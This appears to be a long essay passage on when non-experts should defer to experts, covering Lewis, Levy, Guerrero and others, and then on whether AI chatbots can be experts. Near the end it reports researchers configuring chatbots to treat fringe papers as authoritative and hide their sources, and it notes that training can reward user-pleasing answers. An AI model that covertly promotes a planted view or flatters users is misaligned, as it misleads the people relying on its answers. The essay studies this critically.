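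Lewis's main argument concerns Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing all the evidence, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and should settle on 60%. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right answer cannot depend on which of them one is. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he would be counting his own opinion twice.

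Meeting in the middle makes sense here because Adam and Beatrice have seen the same evidence. Lewis would have them do so even if they had only told each other their probabilities, but this is less convincing, because if they had started from even odds and examined separate evidence, multiplying their ratios would give 73%.

Lewis thinks a layperson should usually move much more than halfway towards the view of a real expert. He compares the layperson's judgement to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, which nobody should adjust to match a sundial. If the experts are divided, he advises having little confidence in any answer.

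Lewis also considers people who think they have found a decisive argument. Students of introductory economics learn that a minimum wage should put low-paid workers out of work, but he cites a poll in which 38 American economists were fairly evenly divided on whether it would. The economists all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know something that the students do not. To anyone who dismisses experts as biased, Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Amateurs may have the same political biases as professional economists, and they know less economics.

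Oliver Habryka, who has worked on the design of online discussion platforms, debated this with Lewis at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the transcript, Habryka agreed with much of the theory but expected people to misapply it. They would have to decide who the experts are, and might fail to notice when they had become the experts themselves. Mistakes would also spread if people mainly copied each other, as happens in market panics.

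Habryka prefers to look at how people reach their conclusions. He thinks that in many fields a few general skills, such as making rough numerical estimates and separating causes from correlations, matter more than detailed knowledge. He compares a traditional builder, who has learned by trial and error which structures stay up, with a physicist who understands forces but has worked on only one building. He would trust the physicist more with the next building.

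Lewis and Habryka also disagreed about a friend who spends some time online and concludes, against the experts, that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Lewis would give this conclusion almost no weight, and says it should make no difference if you did the searching yourself. Habryka would give a stranger who said this perhaps a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because he knows of no large group of experts who reliably answer such questions. If he knew that the friend reasoned well, he might change his mind substantially, since he could see the friend's methods but not the experts'. He would be far more dismissive of someone who claimed to have overturned a well-established result in mathematics, where experts have repeatedly shown that their methods work.

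Lewis replied that Habryka was probably overrating the people around him, and asked how carefully he had checked their track records. Lewis's argument is stronger, because someone who seems to reason well may only be confident or share the listener's assumptions, and seeing a friend's methods does not show how often those methods give the right answer.

Lewis and Habryka disagree less when there is a track record. Lewis says that if superforecasters have been more accurate than intelligence analysts, the modest course is to follow the superforecasters. Habryka could accept this as an example of judging people by how well their methods work. They still disagree about how far such skill extends. Habryka said he would be torn between a superforecaster and a good physicist from a top university on whether cold fusion is possible. He thought he might well trust a superforecaster who had a week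 to work on the question more than an average physicist. Lewis puts more weight on knowledge of the subject. The forecasting tournaments do not settle this, because they mostly tested predictions about world events within a year.

A listener who follows Lewis's rule still has to judge whose opinions belong in the consensus. Lewis illustrates this with the existence of God. Theologians and most of the world's population believe in God, philosophers generally do not, and philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, mostly do. He admits that people can choose their experts to get the answer they want. A listener can reduce this risk by deciding who counts as an expert before finding out what they think.

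Habryka's case is strongest for people who are trying to learn or discover something. He says a good mathematics student disbelieves a strange axiom at first and tries to find out what is wrong with it, instead of accepting it because mathematicians do. Lewis agrees that researchers should form their own views and argue for them, as long as they would still bet on the consensus if they had to.

People who do this should tell others both opinions. As Lewis acknowledges in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, deference can itself lead to double counting. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing it. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages all three. If Beatrice tells him only her new figure, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. If she tells him her original figure, he gets 53%.

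## How well non-experts do, and whether the checks help when trust is divided

Most of the checks described so far are simple enough to write down as instructions, but they may fail the people who need them most, such as someone who distrusts universities or doesn't know which of two camps to believe. Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that they do fail these people, and that philosophers should stop looking for better checks.

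### Levy's argument

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources of evidence are the right things to look at, and that people already use them. He also thinks people can gain knowledge by trusting experts. But Goldman also wanted the evidence to give novices grounds for their trust, so that we could distinguish listeners who trust well from those who trust badly. Levy denies that it can do this in the disputes that matter.

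In a long-running dispute, both sides usually have capable advocates, so the side that is wrong can challenge every check. A non-expert then has to judge the challenge, which takes knowledge of the field.

| Check | How the side that is wrong can respond | What the listener would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Give smooth, well-prepared rebuttals | Whether the rebuttals are sound |
| Agreement of other experts | Accuse the majority of groupthink | How much these experts should rely on one another |
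| Credentials and appraisals | Produce people with excellent credentials | Whose appraisals deserve trust |
| Interests and biases | Say that mainstream scientists need grants and prestige | How much each incentive distorts research |
| Track records | Call the other side's successes fabricated or irrelevant | How researchers gathered and analysed the data |

Levy's argument about agreement goes beyond Goldman's point that copied opinions add nothing. Scientists have to depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Too much dependence would make a consensus worthless, but the right amount differs between fields such as computational linguistics and glaciology, and Levy thinks only people in a field know what it is. Citation counts don't solve the problem, since scientists rarely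 cite people they regard, rightly or wrongly, as cranks.

Track records can be hard to read even in everyday cases. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Finding that out would require comparing many drivers assigned to mechanics at random. Public disputes are even harder to judge. Judging the COVID-19 lockdowns means weighing the deaths they prevented against the harm from a weaker economy, and experts still disagree about how many people the 2008 recession killed. One estimate is more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other researchers find that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession.

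People often answer the complaint about grants by saying that any scientist who overturned the consensus on climate change would become famous. Levy replies that this would take years of work and help from many other laboratories, which a dissenter would struggle to get. He doesn't think climate scientists are as compromised as the people industry pays to deny warming, but he thinks a novice who seriously wonders whether they are has no reliable way to find out.

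Levy then compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser. If a virologist's verdict on economics is unreliable despite the virologist's training in weighing evidence, a novice's verdict on a dispute between economists should be at least as unreliable. Learning that someone reached a conclusion this way is therefore a reason to doubt it. Even spotting a trespasser takes knowledge. The philosopher Johnny Brennan counts William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser. Levy points out that climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether Happer is one.

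Levy concludes that the checks only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who distrusts a company will distrust the research it funds. He compares viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, with readers of the *New York Times*. Few in either group look up an expert's record. Both groups rely on a caption or a line of introduction, and trust the outlet to have chosen the expert well. He thinks that the viewers who end up with false beliefs about the climate reason in much the same way as the readers, but from a worse starting point, and that checking harder would not help them.

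Levy argues that the disputes that last tend to be those that simple checks can't settle. If anyone could see from the record which side was right, people would have looked and moved on.

### Where the argument holds

This last point is convincing for old and famous disputes, such as the one between Hinton and LeCun, whose credentials are equally good and whose main disagreement no record can yet settle. It does not apply to a patient whose two doctors disagreed this morning, because nobody has checked their claims yet. A phone call might reveal that one doctor is describing a treatment that the national guideline dropped years ago.

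Public disputes can also last because few people check the sources. Anthony Brink misleadingly quoted one of the papers he cited against AZT, and anyone who read it could have noticed, as Weinel did. Levy could say that the reader still trusts the journals to report the research honestly, but Brink trusted them too, or at least relied on them. A check can therefore work between people who trust different institutions if it uses a source both sides accept.

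The replies in the table are also weaker than they look. Dissenters would probably accuse the majority of groupthink whether or not it was true, so the accusation is almost no evidence of groupthink. A listener who had already allowed for some copying among experts has no reason to allow for more after hearing it. When nearly all the experts agree, a rough estimate of their independence is often enough, though Levy is right that an outsider cannot measure it exactly.

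The comparison with trespassing has a similar limit. Trespassers are unreliable compared with experts in the field, but novices choosing between experts are usually trying to do better than a coin toss. Levy gives good reasons to think novices will often be wrong in hard cases, but he does not measure how often.

### What people do with the same credentials

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested how people recognise experts in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They asked 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading a book on a disputed subject and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The fictional author had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some people read an extract in which he said the danger from climate change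 was well established, and others read one in which he said the evidence was too uncertain.

People with egalitarian and communal values were much more likely to call him an expert when he warned of the danger, and people who favoured hierarchy and individualism when he played it down. The researchers found the same kind of split over nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed handguns.

The result suggests that credentials are unlikely to settle political arguments. It also doesn't quite fit Levy's account, which says that each side responds to credentials from the institutions it trusts. In this experiment the institutions were the same in both versions, and people accepted or discounted them depending on the expert's conclusion. Some of this may be reasonable, because someone who is already sure that the Earth is warming has grounds to think less of a scientist who doubts it, just as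 most people would think less of an astronomer who said that the Earth was flat. But people on both sides did this, and they cannot both have been right to be so sure.

Critics reply that this research exaggerates how fixed people's views are. If people only accept experts who share their values, telling them about a scientific consensus should drive the two sides further apart, but experiments have mostly not found this.

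Lack of knowledge causes a different kind of error. Psychologists who study the Dunning–Kruger effect argue that recognising a right answer often takes the same skills as producing one. Someone who cannot construct a valid argument, for instance, will also struggle to recognise one. David Dunning's review *On Identifying Human Capital* applies this to judging other people. He describes the "flawed evaluator", who misses the best ideas and the most capable colleagues because of gaps in their own expertise.

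This would explain why the social scientists who marked the 2015 test of Collins's knowledge gave the gravitational-wave physicists no more credit than anyone else. But it mainly affects judgements of what an expert says. A person who can't follow a proof can still find out whether other mathematicians have accepted it. Dunning's work therefore gives good reason to judge experts by outside evidence, but much less reason to think that non-experts can't judge them at all.

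### How much people trust scientists

Levy's problem would matter most if many people distrusted scientists altogether, but surveys suggest that they don't. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and a large international team, reports a survey of 71,922 people. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and in most countries most people trusted them.

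*Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) cites American surveys that put confidence in scientific and medical institutions at about 40% in the three decades before the COVID-19 pandemic and below 30% during it. These figures are lower than the international results partly because the questions differ, so they are better evidence of the change over time than of the level of confidence.

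Averages also hide a political divide that has grown in the United States. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) quotes the sociologist Gil Eyal, who reports that in the early 1970s conservatives were more likely than moderates or liberals to say they had a great deal of confidence in science. By 2010 they were the least likely, after a fall of about 12%, and the fall was especially large among conservatives with degrees. Graduates can presumably look up a scientist's credentials more easily than most people, so inability to check is unlikely to be the main cause.

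Watson also cites a British finding on genetically modified food. People who had only heard about a product made fairly sensible estimates of its safety. When they heard that the British government was satisfied that it was safe, their confidence fell sharply. Levy would expect this, because people extend their feelings about an endorser, including distrust, to what it endorses.

These surveys measure how much people trust scientists, not whether they trust the right ones. Someone can trust scientists in general and still believe that the real scientists are the ones who doubt vaccines.

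### Teaching people to check sources

Levy doubts that instruction would help much. He thinks few people need to be told to extend their trust to new sources, and even fewer both need the instruction and could follow it. Research on how people judge websites is one of the few direct tests of his view.

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, then at Stanford University, compared 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). In one task, participants looked at articles about bullying on two websites and decided which site was more reliable. One site belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a far smaller group that had split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples.

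All the fact-checkers chose the Academy. Many of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and most of the students preferred the splinter group. The historians and students tended to study each page itself, and were impressed by things like a professional layout, a list of references or an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers glanced at the page and then opened new browser tabs to look up the organisation behind it in other sources. This method, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, was faster and more accurate than studying the page.

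The historians' results are striking because historians judge sources for a living. They were trained to read a document closely, which works well in an archive but makes it easier for a convincing website to mislead them. The fact-checkers knew no more about medicine than the historians did, but they had a better method, which takes minutes to explain.

Later trials tested whether students could learn lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues trained teachers in an American school district to give six 50-minute lessons in government classes. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in matched classes who did not. In an earlier, smaller trial, *Improving university students' web savvy* (2019), McGrew and colleagues taught two 75-minute lessons to university students.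 When tested again about five weeks later, these students were more likely to have improved than others who had taken the same course without the lessons.

The trials have limits. Researchers who had developed the lessons also designed the tests, which used tasks much like those in the lessons. Five weeks is not long. Students who know they are taking a test may check sources more carefully than they would at home. The trials also provide little evidence about committed partisans, since most of the tasks concerned organisations the students had never heard of.

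As Levy would point out, lateral reading still extends trust the reader already has, so it works only if the reader has some confidence in the newspapers or encyclopedias that the search turns up. But most of the students who preferred the splinter group had no objection to mainstream medicine. Their trust was sensible enough, but they failed to apply it because it did not occur to them to leave the page. The trials therefore count against Levy's claim that people already use the checks about as well as anyone can expect.

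### Replies to Levy

Anderson would say that this was her point. She thinks the criteria are reliable as they stand but people are unwilling to use them, so she recommends contact between people with different politics and exposure to a wider range of information. Levy disagrees. He thinks the criteria would not work even for someone willing to use them, if that person had started out trusting the wrong sources.

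Each of them is right about some people. Kahan's experiment supports Anderson in that its participants could recognise a distinguished scientist, and did so whenever they liked the conclusion. But someone who thinks universities are corrupt will get little from Anderson's ladder of expertise, however sincerely they use it, because almost every rung depends on universities and the bodies that fund them.

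Brennan takes a position between the two. He thinks novices find Anderson's criteria much harder to use than she supposes, especially if they already hold false opinions. He recommends that people examine themselves as critically as they examine the experts. They could write down in advance which credentials count, or ask whether the same degree, funding or record would seem as impressive, or as suspicious, if the expert had reached the opposite conclusion. People who honestly tried this in Kahan's experiment should have rated the scientist about the same in both versions.

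Brennan calls his own optimism reserved, and in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective he agreed that Watson and Martin Hinton were right to temper it further. One difficulty is that if people with poor judgement are also poor at noticing it, those who most need to examine themselves will be the worst at doing so. Writing the criteria down in advance helps a little, because written criteria are harder to reinterpret afterwards.

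Even someone who takes all reasonable care can end up trusting a fraud. In a published conversation, Nguyen and Brennan discuss what C. Thi Nguyen calls "hostile epistemology", the study of how people's surroundings exploit the weak points in their thinking. People don't have time to examine everything, so they rely on shortcuts, and anyone who knows the shortcuts can exploit them.

The most practical reply to Levy is that a check can be useful even if it doesn't convert anyone who is already committed. A parent who heard Andrew Wakefield's claims on the news in 1998 and felt unsure probably trusted the family doctor and had nothing against medical journals. Learning how small the study was, and how little the team had concluded from it, could well have settled the matter for that parent. It would not have persuaded a parent who already believed the journals were part of a cover-up.

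Levy says the checks fail both for people on the wrong side of a dispute and for people who are at a loss. His case is much stronger for the first group. Few people are so at a loss that they trust no institution, and he concedes that reminding people to look at an expert's funding or credentials sometimes helps those who already place their trust well. If most undecided people are like the unsure parent, this concession covers a large share of the people Goldman wanted to help.

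### Changing the surroundings instead

Levy would rather make the signs people use to judge experts more reliable than try to make people better judges. He compares the present with the growth of cities, when buyers could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation. Governments passed laws on food quality, and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges with their own rules, so shoppers today can buy flour without testing it for chalk. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news outlets reach more people, real experts are easier to find than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

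He gives few details, and admits that such arrangements could give governments and companies dangerous power. His own argument also raises a problem, because somebody has to decide which news outlets are reliable, and people who distrust the mainstream will not accept that choice. But changing people's surroundings has one advantage over giving them advice, which is that they can benefit from seeing fewer frauds without accepting a theory of expertise or even noticing the change.

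In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero makes a more concrete proposal. It concerns what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one person knows far more about a subject than another, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the less informed person some reason to doubt the expert. Buying a car from a dealer is an obvious example, but Guerrero thinks much of law, medicine and politics also fits the description.

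Guerrero argues that when an expert may have a reason to lie, as a surgeon may when explaining why an operation went badly, a listener should not accept what the expert says without first finding out something about the expert. Even a true statement may not give the listener knowledge, because the listener could easily have met an expert who said something false and would not have noticed the difference. Philosophers who say that people may trust testimony by default are usually thinking of cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to lie.

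A listener may need to find out up to four things: whether the speaker is an expert, is more expert than a rival, and is sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Guerrero finds that each common check answers only some of these questions. A medical licence is evidence of expertise but almost no evidence of sincerity. Declaring an interest does not show that anyone is an expert, and it often tells listeners what they already knew, such as that a car dealer wants to sell cars. He thinks that a visible record of success and a record of honesty would together be enough to justify trust, but that people can rarely find both.

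Giving experts a stake in being right can sometimes make trust unnecessary. Guerrero mentions the China Southern Airlines officials responsible for protecting the airline from the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would crash computers at the start of the year 2000. Those officials were on a flight when the year began. Passengers did not need to understand the software to see that the officials had a strong reason to get it right. This works only when outsiders can observe the result, and a badly chosen target can make matters worse. For instance, tying executives' pay to the share price has led some of them to commit fraud to raise it.

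For other cases, Guerrero proposes a public Database of Experts. Each entry would list a person's qualifications and work, successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty, such as faked data or misleading quotations. Experts and members of the public could add information, a neutral body would check it, and others could mark it as contested. A person's refusal to take part would be a reason for caution.

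Courts, parliaments and journalists could then pick experts from the database at random. This may be the most valuable part of the idea, because it stops them from choosing an expert who holds a convenient opinion. Suppose 97% of the specialists in a field agree on something. A television producer who wants a debate can always find one of the other 3%, and viewers will see what looks like an even split. A random sample of 100 specialists would contain about three dissenters on average, and very rarely more than about eight. Viewers could then see how unusual the dissenting view was without having to judge the dissenters' credentials.

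Guerrero acknowledges that the database would need funding that did not corrupt it, and that it would not help much when everyone in a field shares the same bias. He also notes that critics have accused existing rating services of favouring businesses that pay them. Someone would still have to decide who qualifies for an entry, which brings back the problem of choosing the Owls. People who thought the neutral body was a front for the establishment would ignore it. Levy's argument therefore applies to the database as well, though with less force, because a random draw is easier to explain and watch than a committee's choice.

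### Whether public trust makes someone an authority

Giubilini and colleagues give public trust a larger role than Levy or Guerrero does. They argue that on matters that affect the public, a person must be trusted as an expert to be one. Their article appeared online in 2023 and in a 2025 issue of the journal *Diametros*, alongside several replies.

Their main example is the COVID-19 vaccination of healthy children aged 12 to 15. In September 2021 the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend it. It said the medical benefit was too small to justify a universal programme, given the uncertainty about a link between the vaccines and inflammation of the heart muscle. American health officials were recommending them for the same age group. A few days later the British government went ahead with vaccination, citing wider benefits such as fewer disruptions to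 school.

Giubilini and colleagues think Goldman's criteria would have been of little use to a parent. The experts on both sides had similar credentials and records, each side had plenty of support, and parents could not tell how far political pressure had affected either. Like Collins, they reject definitions of expertise based on true beliefs. They define an expert's authority as how far people trust that expert to give reliable information in the field. Experts can earn this trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and the value judgements behind their advice.

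Watson objects that this confuses being believed with deserving belief. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. If the public trusted creationists and evolutionary biologists equally, it would be odd to conclude that they had equal authority. Watson also imagines readers comparing old writings by believers in miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease, with work by supporters of germ theory. Even if the miasma theorists seemed more humble and honest, the readers would have no good reason to give up germ theory.

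Watson is right about this. Someone choosing between experts gets no help from hearing that the authority is whoever people trust. Giubilini and colleagues say they are not trying to solve that problem. Their account makes more sense as a description of influence, which experts lose when the public stops listening to them. They report that by early 2023 only about 10% of parents in the United States and Canada had chosen to vaccinate children under five against COVID-19, although most experts presumably thought the vaccines beneficial.

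The two sides also disagree about whether openness builds trust. Watson's counterexample is Climategate, in which someone released private emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Many people mistook ordinary scientific behaviour for fraud, and trust suffered. Giubilini and colleagues can point to a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced between 2015 and 2017 despite warnings from a group of experts. The harm these experts had predicted occurred, and trust in vaccines in general collapsed in the communities affected.

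These cases conflict less than they seem to, because the emails were private remarks without any explanation, whereas Giubilini and colleagues want experts to explain their doubts when they give advice. Neither case is an experiment, so they don't show how most people react to an honest statement of uncertainty. Another contributor, Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from the virtues of individual experts to the trustworthiness of institutions, which is closer to Levy's approach.

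Watson advises people to build relationships with experts in neighbouring fields. Someone who knows a good nurse or pharmacist can ask them which specialists to take seriously, much as doctors and nurses on a hospital team correct one another's mistakes. This is sensible, but it favours people who have such friends. Watson says that others may have to suspend judgement, and that everyone should do so when the experts in a field are divided.

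A parent in September 2021 could suspend judgement but still had to decide about the vaccine, and it helped to know what the disagreement was about. According to *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (2025), from the same issue of the journal, the main problem was that people had not settled which benefits should count, and for whom, rather than scientific dissent. The British committee had considered mainly the child's own health and found the margin of benefit small. A parent who learned this could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as a vulnerable grandparent at home or the prospect of more missed school, without first working out which country had the better experts.

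## Which signs of expertise carry over to AI systems

A parent with the same question today might ask a chatbot. OpenAI says that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week (quoted in Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*). Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. Users who don't know the subject are in much the same position as they would be with a human expert, but they learned which signs of expertise to use from dealing with people.

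### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Goldman's definition of an expert requires many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions. Whether a language model believes anything is debatable, but a listener mainly wants true answers, so we can test a model for true answers instead of true beliefs.

In some fields, current models easily meet the first requirement. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model, eleven questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Two physicists on the team scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The questions were basic, such as whether gravitational waves exist, but most people would do much worse.

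The second requirement is more contentious. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down solutions for them to absorb. They tested this with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host puts a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne asked whether the contestant should switch if the game took place after an apocalypse.

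All 20 chatbots that Collins and Thorne tried in April 2025 recommended switching. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a goat, which provides milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. But the comparison favours the people. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle to them, which gave them a reason to look for what was different about the new one. Collins and Thorne also left out four replies, two of which said only yes or no and didn't mention goats.

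By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so there were no written proofs for them to copy. Collins and Thorne's conclusion that models fail as soon as someone asks a kind of question nobody has written about is therefore no longer true in general. They make an exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and mathematics may be close to that. Their argument is stronger for fields where experts still disagree about which results to take seriously. On Goldman's definition, an AI system may therefore be an expert in one field and not in another, even if it sounds the same in both.

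### Fluency without membership

AI systems do much worse on Collins's definition, which requires full membership of an expert group. Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that language models come closer to human socialisation than earlier kinds of AI, but get it from the internet and not from a society. Children first learn to speak and to tell truth from falsehood in a family, then learn to write, and later take up specialist subjects. Language models skip the first stage and start with written text, which mixes sound views with conspiracy theories. Developers then try to correct the results, partly by asking people to rank a model's answers and training the model to give the kind those people prefer.

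Like Collins among the physicists, language models can discuss gravitational waves without being able to build a detector. This seems to fit the idea of interactional expertise, and it supports his view that language carries much of what practitioners know. But Collins and Evans also held that people acquire this fluency by talking with specialists, not by reading alone. If a model trained mainly on text could pass as a physicist among physicists, either conversation matters less than they thought or their test does not detect what conversation adds.

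Some answers to specialised questions suggest that models still miss things a specialist would notice. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, in which a black hole as heavy as 1,000 Suns was spiralling together with a neutron star as heavy as ten. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 Suns, and LIGO could not have detected a pair with such a heavy black hole. Only one or two models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second.

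This is weak evidence that the models lacked tacit knowledge, since the limit for neutron stars is in textbooks and the prompt asked for a journal article, not a check of the claim. Giving a current model the test that Collins took in 2015 would be more informative. The questions would have to be new, because the old ones are now in print, and the physicists marking the answers should not know which came from the model.

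Collins and Thorne make a better case when they argue that language models cannot judge well what scientists should ignore, because specialists learn to do this in conversation. For an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. The physicists chose not to study it further, though one said it was professionally done. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had few scientific achievements, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity.

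A model that can search the web could look up an author's record or a journal's reputation. Models can also repeat specialists' judgements once these are in writing. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked nearly 20 chatbots whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them correctly said no.

Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, object to treating chatbots as experts because people earn that status by developing skills and judgement that others come to recognise. This is a good reason not to give a chatbot a professor's standing, but a language model can give true answers without belonging to any specialist community, so a listener needs other evidence to judge those answers.

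### How people judge advice from AI

Landrum and colleagues tested how much it matters whether health advice appears to come from a person. In July 2025 they told 1,502 American adults that the advice they were reading came from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One case was about diet and cholesterol, and another was about chest discomfort. Half the participants read advice that fitted common expectations. The rest read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

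On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Whether people expected the advice mattered about as much, with averages of 3.46 for expected advice and 3.12 for unexpected advice. Unexpected advice lost more credibility when it concerned chest discomfort, understandably, since staying at home with a heart attack could be fatal.

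People who were sceptical of doctors tended to see the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18. Landrum and colleagues suggest that such people may see AI as more impartial than medical institutions. If so, a chatbot might reach some of the people who Levy thinks cannot be helped by better checks, but it could just as easily reinforce their mistakes.

Nobody in the experiment saw wrong advice, so it measured trust in AI, not the ability to recognise its errors. People's stated trust may also differ from their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a multi-country study in which people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either.

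*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated the probability that a random right answer had received a higher estimate than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50 and perfect judgement 1. They made the same calculation with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users do not normally see.

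| Model | Type of question | People's estimates | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice, from school to professional level | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice, from school to professional level | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Short-answer trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. In this experiment and a second one, they also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

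These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so believing them is safer, but people may not find the remaining mistakes any easier to recognise. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that people were overconfident. When they checked claims with the help of explanations or search results, their confidence in their wrong judgements averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

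### Credentials and test scores

A chatbot has no degree or licence. Its nearest equivalents are its name, its developer's reputation and its test scores.

Professional titles are the weakest of these signs. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the AI nurse gained no significant advantage over ChatGPT from its medical title and training. People were right to give the title little weight, because a developer can call a product a nurse without the qualifications a person needs to use that title.

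A well-known model can also give very different answers depending on how someone sets it up. Collins and colleagues built two more chatbots on GPT-5.1 by giving each one ten papers from viXra, a website for fringe science. They instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the researchers did not have to retrain the model.

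The new chatbots gave fluent, detailed answers to the same eleven questions, but the physicists gave those answers marks near zero. One chatbot answered that the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best ways of packing spheres together, although physicists know of no such connection. The team's non-physicists said they could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without the physicists' help. The team did not test members of the public, but the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that most would not have done much better.

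Test scores are more useful because they measure whether answers are right. But it is riskier to generalise from a model's score than from a person's. Someone who passes a physics exam can usually answer easier physics questions too. Collins and Thorne describe how Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat was to be alive a day after being shut in a box with a radioactive isotope. GPT-4o answered 50%, which is the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. Newer models may well get this right, but the example shows why a model's good answer to a hard question is weaker evidence that it can answer easy ones than a person's would be.

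### Whose interests an answer serves

A developer may profit from its model's advice, even though the model itself does not. Collins worries that the wealthy founders of AI companies decide which values their models should follow. Collins and colleagues add that anyone who can adjust a model to remove harmful material can also adjust it to promote a view, which they call "malignment". This is harder to detect than a doctor's conflict of interest. For example, a new user of one of the viXra chatbots would not have seen its instructions or the papers behind its answers.

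People do not seem to assume that AI is impartial. Landrum and colleagues expected participants to see less political bias in egg-freezing advice from an AI system than in advice from a nurse, but found no such difference.

Training can also favour answers that please the user. If the people who rank a model's answers cannot tell which are true, they may reward answers that merely sound convincing. The size of this effect is unclear, because these people may know more than the participants in these experiments, and developers can train models on questions with known answers.

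Listeners can allow for an AI system's bias as they would for a human expert's, by asking which answer would benefit the adviser. A system trained to please is often biased towards the answer the user hopes to hear. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that a mole is harmless should be less reassured by a yes than someone who asked a neutral question. An unwelcome answer deserves extra weight, as does a company-funded study that criticises the company's drug.

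### Fluency and stated confidence

Collins and colleagues argue that citizens often take fluency as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other reliable indicators. This makes some sense with people, since it took Collins years to learn to talk like a physicist. But a language model can write technical prose on almost any subject in seconds. If its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how likely the listener thinks an answer is to be right.

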